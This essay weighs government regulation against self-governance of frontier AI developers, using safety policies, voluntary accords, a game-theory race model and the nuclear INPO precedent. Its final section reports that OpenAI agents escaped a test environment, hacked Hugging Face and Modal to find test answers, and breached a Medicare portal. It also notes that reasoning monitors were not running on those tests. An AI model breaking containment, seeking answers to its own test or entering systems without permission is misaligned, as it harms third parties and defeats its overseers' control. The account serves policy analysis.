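# Government control of frontier AI or self-governance by its developers: the arguments, tested on ten cases

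## Who could control frontier AI, and the three arguments about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named eight examples from March 2025, five by American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and three by Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). Few other companies can afford to build a frontier system, which costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted only five to ten American firms that do.

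A few company boards decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. People disagree about whether governments should take over some or all of those decisions.

Unlike in most industries, some of the companies' own leaders are asking for regulation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress for binding safety rules on 30 November 2026, and that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, opposed Amodei's plan on the grounds that it would benefit large companies. Others think the plan is far too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders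 want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### The ladder of control

"Government control" covers arrangements that have little in common. Here they are in order of increasing government control, starting with the one that leaves everything to the company.

1. Company policy: the developer writes its own safety rules, applies them and may change them.
2. Voluntary agreement with a government: the developer promises certain conduct, and no legal penalty follows if it breaks the promise.
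3. Disclosure law: the developer must publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents, but still decides what to release.
4. Outside audit: an independent evaluator tests the models or checks the developer's safety practice.
5. Pre-deployment approval: the developer may not release a model until a public body has cleared it.
6. Power to halt a model: a public body may order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, even one already in use.
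7. State equity stake: the state owns part of the company, with or without votes.
8. Public ownership: the state owns or runs the developer, usually after nationalising it.

Company policies and voluntary agreements are forms of self-governance. Regulation means binding rules that a state sets for private developers and backs with penalties, including disclosure laws, approval requirements and the power to halt a model. Audits can belong to either category, depending on whether the law requires them. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, though no law required it to. A developer that chooses its own evaluator may pick an undemanding one. Anthropic (2026) called this "evaluator shopping" in its June 2026 policy framework and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators, with the best ones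 assigned to developers at random.

A voluntary agreement can do very little to constrain the companies that sign it. Six technology companies signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026. Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. But developers can also feel pressure to take part in a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day pathway by which developers may show the government a model before release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expected them to do so.

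The order of the ladder is rough near the top, because owning a company and having authority over it are different things. A regulator that can halt a model has more control than most shareholders. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, as Kalash noted in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026). Without votes, that stake would bring in money but give the government no say over any model. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions a current proposal for a "golden share", which would give the state a veto where public safety is at risk but hardly any of the capital.

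### Four roles of the state

A state can deal with frontier AI as a regulator, which sets rules for companies and checks that they follow them. It can also be an owner or operator that runs a system itself, or a customer, as when an army buys access to a model. Finally, it can be a keeper of secrets that do damage if they leak, such as classified files, software flaws that its spies hope to exploit, and perhaps one day the weights of a model (the numbers that training produces, which let whoever has them run it).

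These jobs need different skills. An agency that wrecks a benefits system has failed as an operator, which is a good reason not to hand it an AI company but a much weaker reason to stop another agency from reading safety reports. When a government lets a secret tool leak, that is evidence about its security, which matters much more if it will hold model weights than if it will fine companies for missing a deadline.

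These roles overlap, though. A body that tests unreleased models is both a regulator and a keeper of secrets. Some weaknesses, such as a shortage of engineers, may affect a government in every role. One role can also interfere with another. Kalash worries that a state with shares in an AI company will be slower to investigate it, and wants any stake held by a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would keep the state out of ownership and make it a referee.

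### The argument from harm to others

The case for regulation usually begins with externalities, which are harms to people other than those who decide to take the risk. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, its developer may lose customers or a lawsuit, but the harm to patients is greater.

This gets worse in a race, where each developer cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do the same. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen. Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can think itself responsible even though the race as a whole is irresponsible.

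The argument then runs:

1. Frontier AI can seriously harm people who had no say in its development or release.
2. Competing developers will take too little care on their own, because others bear much of the cost and because rivals will overtake anyone who slows down. *(Opponents deny this premise.)*
3. Binding rules can make all developers take more care at once, and the harm they prevent is worth more than they cost.
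4. Therefore the state should regulate frontier AI.

People usually compare frontier AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which modern life depends on and which kill many people when badly designed. Amodei made this comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, and concluded that a government should be able to block a frontier model that fails safety tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He is an interested party, since his company would have to follow the rules and might also gain from them.

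Sacks disputes the claim about competition. He argued in September that companies that want to slow down can do so without Washington's permission, as Bolt reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Some evidence supports him, because Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, though no law required it to. But one company's six-week delay is weak evidence about whether its rivals would wait too, or whether it could hold off for six months. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the same competition for customers and investors is the reason not to let the industry police itself.

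Other opponents accept that companies will be careless and doubt that the state would do any better.

### The argument from government failure

Government failure is harm or waste caused by the state's own incentives, ignorance or misuse of power. The idea is a counterweight to that of market failure, because when companies get something wrong, officials would not necessarily get it right.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. This can happen without bribery, through a rule with a fixed cost that a large firm can easily pay but that is too high for a small competitor.

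Sacks makes this charge against Amodei's plan. By his figures, reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, so smaller developers would pay too. The worry is fair, but it depends on how the law is drafted. Anthropic's June framework uses the same threshold but covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A law in that form would not cover small companies. Some people who aren't conservatives worry about capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

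Put as premises, the argument is:

1. Governments have often done serious harm with the powers they held.
2. The causes of that harm would also be at work if governments controlled frontier AI. *(Opponents deny this premise.)*
3. Companies' failures would be smaller, or easier to correct, than the government's.
4. Therefore governments should not control frontier AI.

The argument about ignorance draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central authorities lack the scattered knowledge that good economic decisions need. It also draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can foresee early on what a technology will do, and by the time they can, it is hard to change. Amodei sets out both points, though they count against his own side. AI may make the misuse of power worse than the historical record suggests. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*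 describes how soldiers and civil servants restrain a president simply because they have values and interests of their own. Replacing them with software might remove that restraint.

People who reject the argument mostly say that it moves too quickly from one role of the state to another. How far the argument applies also depends on how much control the government takes. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes public ownership and equity stakes but accepts generally applicable regulations as a more sensible answer to the risks. The claim that companies' failures do less harm is also open to doubt. Amodei cites the East India Company, a private firm that took on state powers, and thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

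### The argument from laws against self-harm

Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, coercion is justified only to prevent harm to others, so a person's own good is a reason to advise him but never to force him.

Paternalism, which Mill opposed, means restricting people for their own good without their consent. Seat-belt laws are the standard example, although wearing a belt also spares other people some costs.

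1. States restrict activities by which people mainly harm themselves, and they are right to do so. *(Opponents deny the second half of this premise.)*
2. If a state may restrict people for their own good, it has at least as strong a reason to restrict conduct that endangers others.
3. Frontier AI endangers others.
4. Therefore the state may restrict frontier AI.

Nobody disputes that such laws exist. A follower of Mill replies that a bad law doesn't justify another law, but can still accept the conclusion more directly, because the harm principle allows a state to prevent danger to others. The conclusion is only that a state may act, which leaves open whether it would act well.

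### The case for self-governance

Defenders of self-governance have a positive case too, beyond the complaint that governments do badly.

1. Expertise: developers understand their models better than any public body does.
2. Speed: a company can rewrite a safety rule in weeks, while a legislature may need years.
3. Reputation: customers and recruits reward careful companies, so developers have reason to put their knowledge and speed to good use. *(Opponents deny that this reason is strong enough.)*
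4. Plurality: when several companies decide separately, one bad decision does not bind them all.
5. Therefore developers should write and apply their own safety rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, to show how AI can outpace the law. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it that September, and OpenAI then released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from working longer on each question instead of from larger training. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold and still beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, so the bill's measure of danger was out of date within weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the government is short of technical expertise, but they do not conclude that companies should be left alone. They would aim the law at large developers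 and stop trying to define dangerous models.

Amodei says Anthropic had the same trouble with its own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the effort. Anthropic could rewrite the policy. That freedom is an advantage, but it also lets a company drop a rule that has become expensive.

Companies that know about a danger may not disclose it, either. Bommasani and colleagues note that tobacco companies suppressed independent research and that oil companies recorded climate risks in internal documents. They say they are not accusing AI developers of the same motives, and they recommend a "trust but verify" approach that uses the industry's expertise and has outsiders check its claims.

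The argument for self-governance depends mostly on reputation, because expertise and speed serve whatever goal a company has. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says that those companies then "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The evidence is his own recollection, and he grants that the method works best for a company in the lead, which speeds up the whole field by being there. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy the leader's hurry along with its safety practices. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

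Thierer's case for plurality relies on the idea that markets are a process of discovery, in which many firms try many things and everyone learns from the failures. This works well when failures stay small. If one careless release could hurt people everywhere, having many developers becomes a problem, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful one. Five to ten firms is a small plurality anyway, though it is more than the single decision-maker that full public ownership could produce.

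### What cases can and cannot settle

Several of the disputed premises are claims about how companies and governments behave, so records of their behaviour in medicine, aviation, nuclear energy, public administration and road safety are relevant to AI. Bommasani and colleagues defend using such comparisons, along with modelling and simulation, because policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may address the wrong risk if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for proof.

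However, the ten cases were hand-picked and are too few for statistics. Disasters lead to inquiries, court files and books, but there is almost nothing to read about an agency that quietly does its job or a company that held back a dangerous product without announcing it. Well-documented cases therefore tend to make both governments and companies look worse than they are, and nobody knows by how much for each.

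We also cannot see what would have happened under the other arrangement. When a regulator blocks a product, nobody can identify the people this saved or the people who would have benefited from the product. If a company polices itself and nothing goes wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether it was careful or lucky. The most useful cases are those in which two countries treated the same product differently, or one country changed its rules while the product stayed the same.

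## Company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

Developers publish their safety policies and keep revising them, so outsiders can examine the short record of self-governance. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

### How a safety policy works

Most of these policies consist of if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stricter safeguards if a model turns out to have it.

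Biological weapons are the best-developed example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic effects. The matching safeguards include classifiers (programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content), limits on who can use the model, and precautions against theft of its weights. Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025.

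It did so without knowing whether its models had crossed the line. In a post explaining its latest policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but a model that passes these tests may still be little help in a laboratory. Anthropic has supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

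Other thresholds are even harder to test for. One applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. No test can settle whether a model could do that, so someone has to judge.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development and release of models may go ahead. They also decide whether the Risk Report that the company publishes on its models every three to six months is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. The board can change the safety policy after consulting the trust.

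Anthropic has added some checks on these decisions, but the employees and outside reviewers involved cannot stop a release. Employees can read the full Risk Reports and report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model above the research threshold and leaves out important information. None of Anthropic's models required such a review in February 2026, although the company was running pilots.

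Other companies seem to have looser arrangements. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The index's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

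### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

Companies have also made safety promises to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased weights and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect, but the White House created no way to check whether companies kept them.

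In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple got 13. The companies did best where a promise cost them little. All 16 published what their models can do, which is also good advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results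 section has 22.9 percent, but the lower figure in its abstract fits the company scores better.)

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models, and a company with good security may have sensible reasons to keep quiet about it. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, and some of them would surely have tested their models anyway.

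I would put more weight on the pattern than on the average.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments, but its members are also the companies with the most money and the most to lose from a scandal.

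At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise, each agreeing to publish thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still asking two of the signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), to publish a full safety framework.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

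Anthropic had made a promise like the Seoul one in its first policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, adds that the pledge covered deployment as well as development.

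Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. It still undertakes to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
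- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. That is exactly the situation in which a race is most dangerous.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also blamed the ambiguous tests, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and a political climate hostile to regulation. Finally, some safeguards may be impossible for any single company to provide. A report by the research organisation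 RAND found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security services.

The last reason is a good one, because a company cannot keep a promise to do the impossible. But the old pledge required Anthropic to stop, which it could still do. The argument about careless rivals is harder to assess. It may be true, but every developer can make it about every other developer, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it ever had to pause under it.

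Anthropic does deserve some credit for how it made the change. It says it considered keeping the pledge and quietly defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but rejected that option. It also has evidence that the earlier policy did some good. Anthropic built better classifiers because it had to comply with the policy, and other companies copied the approach. The policy also served as a draft for regulation, since legislators in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish similar frameworks.

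Anthropic lists three more versions by 26 May 2026, for a total of eight in under three years. Such frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to rely on a particular promise.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors' conduct. For the institute's summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades.

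| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

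These grades are opinions. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute's views affect what it counts. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on judgement, because readers can compare the old and new policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

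The table also contains some evidence against regulation. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which has the most ambitious AI law. A law can require a company to meet a minimum without making it careful in other ways.

### A race between two developers

A small example from game theory shows why companies might abandon promises they sincerely want to keep. Suppose two developers each decide separately whether to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If both are fast, each gets 2. The numbers are invented and measure only how good each result is for the developers.

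| A developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |
| Fast, with an expected fine of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If its rival is fast, the developer gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. Being fast is better by 1 whatever the rival does, which makes it a dominant strategy. Both developers therefore choose to be fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

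A fine can reverse this. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 3 with a 50 percent chance of detection is an expected fine of 1.5. Any expected fine above 1 removes the advantage of being fast, whatever the rival does. Both developers then choose to be careful, both get 3, and neither pays a fine. This is one honest reason for a company to ask for regulation of its own industry.

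However, the regulator has to be able to recognise carelessness. If it sometimes fines careful developers by mistake, the expected fine for a careless developer has to exceed the expected fine for a careful one by more than 1. Given how unsure Anthropic is about its own tests, a regulator could easily make such mistakes.

The arithmetic is the same whether the penalty comes from a state or from elsewhere. If customers and recruits would punish a fast developer by more than 1, self-governance works as well as a fine. Repetition can help too. Suppose the two developers face the same choice repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other is fast, then stays fast for ever. The first developer to go fast gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. It does better to stay careful if it values each round more than half as much as the one before.

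This strategy only works if developers can see what their rivals are doing and there will be later rounds that matter. A company that expects the winner of the race to take everything has little reason to worry about later rounds. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures is a cautious version of the same strategy. It has the same weakness, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether its competitors have such measures.

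Real developers are not always as single-minded as the ones in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems, so they evidently sometimes see a disadvantage in moving fast. The example also leaves out everyone except the developers, and a result that is best for both companies could still be too dangerous for the public.

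### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, is the latest attempt to make developers more careful without a law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord is one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

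The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Technical controls, which monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An external auditor or evaluator, which checks the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

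Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

This arrangement is better designed than the commitments of 2023, which had no auditors, and it now has deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

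Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them and let the public verify the results. The Accord does poorly on precision. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Each company's auditor reports to its board, so the public may learn very little. In the race between developers, the Accord could help them trust one another if they share their auditors' findings, but it adds no fine.

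Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria from political theory. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers were rated failing on four criteria (legitimacy, accountability, resilience and whether the people affected can contest decisions) and strained on the other two. The US regulator of medical devices was rated strong on accountability and on its power to correct mistakes. The EU's AI law was not rated strong or failing on any criterion.

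This result follows partly from the criteria. Rost fails the companies on legitimacy partly because they lack democratic authorisation, which a private company can hardly obtain for itself. He was also the only rater, and he says that his six cases cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of more capable AI. His test of accountability is more useful. It covers whether outsiders can find out what a company did, whether the company must justify itself to a competent body, and whether that body can impose consequences. The Accord's auditors would supply some of the information, and the board committee can discuss it, but the only people who could impose consequences still work for the company or sit on its board.

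### The best precedent: nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

Self-governance has worked much better than this in at least one dangerous industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Before the end of 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, share experience and inspect one another's plants.

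INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who spend days watching operators at work and can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the result with the utility's chief executive. Chief executives also learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

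The utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law would have required each operator to contribute to the compensation. The utilities also had little to gain from another's lower standards, because most sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers.

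INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer pressure failed on its own but became very effective once the NRC had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant had not improved enough. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that the company's management was to blame, and its two top executives left.

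Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the following two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. But in 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage.

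AI developers meet some of INPO's conditions. There are few enough of them for their chief executives to meet as a group, and the leading American ones already have an industry association. The Accord's meetings on standards could develop into something like INPO's meetings. Peer inspection would be harder to copy. Engineers from one utility could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would win customers, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see some of its most valuable secrets. Independent evaluators could inspect developers instead, if they had similar access and all used the same standards.

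AI developers also depend less on one another's safety than nuclear operators do. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure could send customers to a competitor. The developers have no common fund that makes them pay for one another's accidents. INPO could include every operator of an American nuclear plant, but the Accord leaves out Mistral and the Chinese developers, even though people can use their models in the United States.

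AI inspectors would also know less about what to look for than INPO's staff, who could compare dozens of plants with similar equipment and count how often each had to shut down in an emergency. AI evaluators have no equally good measure of how close a model is to causing a disaster, and the model may change before they finish their work.

INPO's secrecy would also be a problem. Plant staff speak openly to its inspectors partly because the reports stay private, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them from a public interest group. The public could accept this because the NRC also inspected plants itself and published much of what it found. If AI developers adopted the same secrecy without such a regulator, the public would have to rely on the developers' own accounts of almost everything.

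The biggest difference is that no US federal agency licenses frontier developers, keeps inspectors on their premises and can close them down for careless management. The government has, however, used export-control law to force a released model offline.

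## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a long task on a computer by itself.) No public body had to approve or supervise the test, so OpenAI alone was responsible for its safety.

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, and about 700 of them took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026).

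The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices unauthorised messages and internet access during training |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI's security team steps in |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents get back onto the internet |
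| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research publish another |

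### Who was harmed and who found out first

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. The agents had gained access to some of its internal datasets and several of its credentials, but it found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets its users share publicly. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the attack to the police, although it had no part in the test that led to the attack. The agents also broke into someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing company.

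Other developers' safeguards made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face wanted to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a victim's requests from a hacker's. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from Z.ai.

OpenAI knew much more than Hugging Face, but Hugging Face worked out what had happened first. The warning from the OpenAI team that noticed the first signs in May did not reach the people who handled the July crash. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and was already using them on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

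OpenAI had a reason to remove some of the other safeguards, since a test of what a model can do is less informative if filters stop it from trying. But monitoring would not have reduced the models' abilities. The case for self-governance relies on developers knowing their own models better than outsiders do, but that knowledge helped little here because it didn't reach the team that needed it.

### Who had a duty to tell whom

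OpenAI probably had no duty under American AI laws to report the attack. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition and concluded that it arguably did not cover the attack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth has several conditions, all of which must hold:

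1. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack cost little money and injured nobody. This condition also defeats much of the purpose of reporting. Officials need information about an incident to judge whether it points to a greater danger, but the law requires a report only if the incident has already demonstrated one.

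California's officials read the law the same way. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it.

OpenAI therefore deserves credit for publishing a detailed report, but it controlled what outsiders could investigate. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Mission Local gives the period they could study as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May. Representative Greg Casar complained that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute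 for public release, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

### The Medicare breach

Hugging Face had already called the police before OpenAI came forward, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. A break-in that the victim never noticed would be a better test of voluntary disclosure.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

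It did so by emailing an address for tips from the public. The government was slow too. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately in future (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue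 agents by Australian inquiry*).
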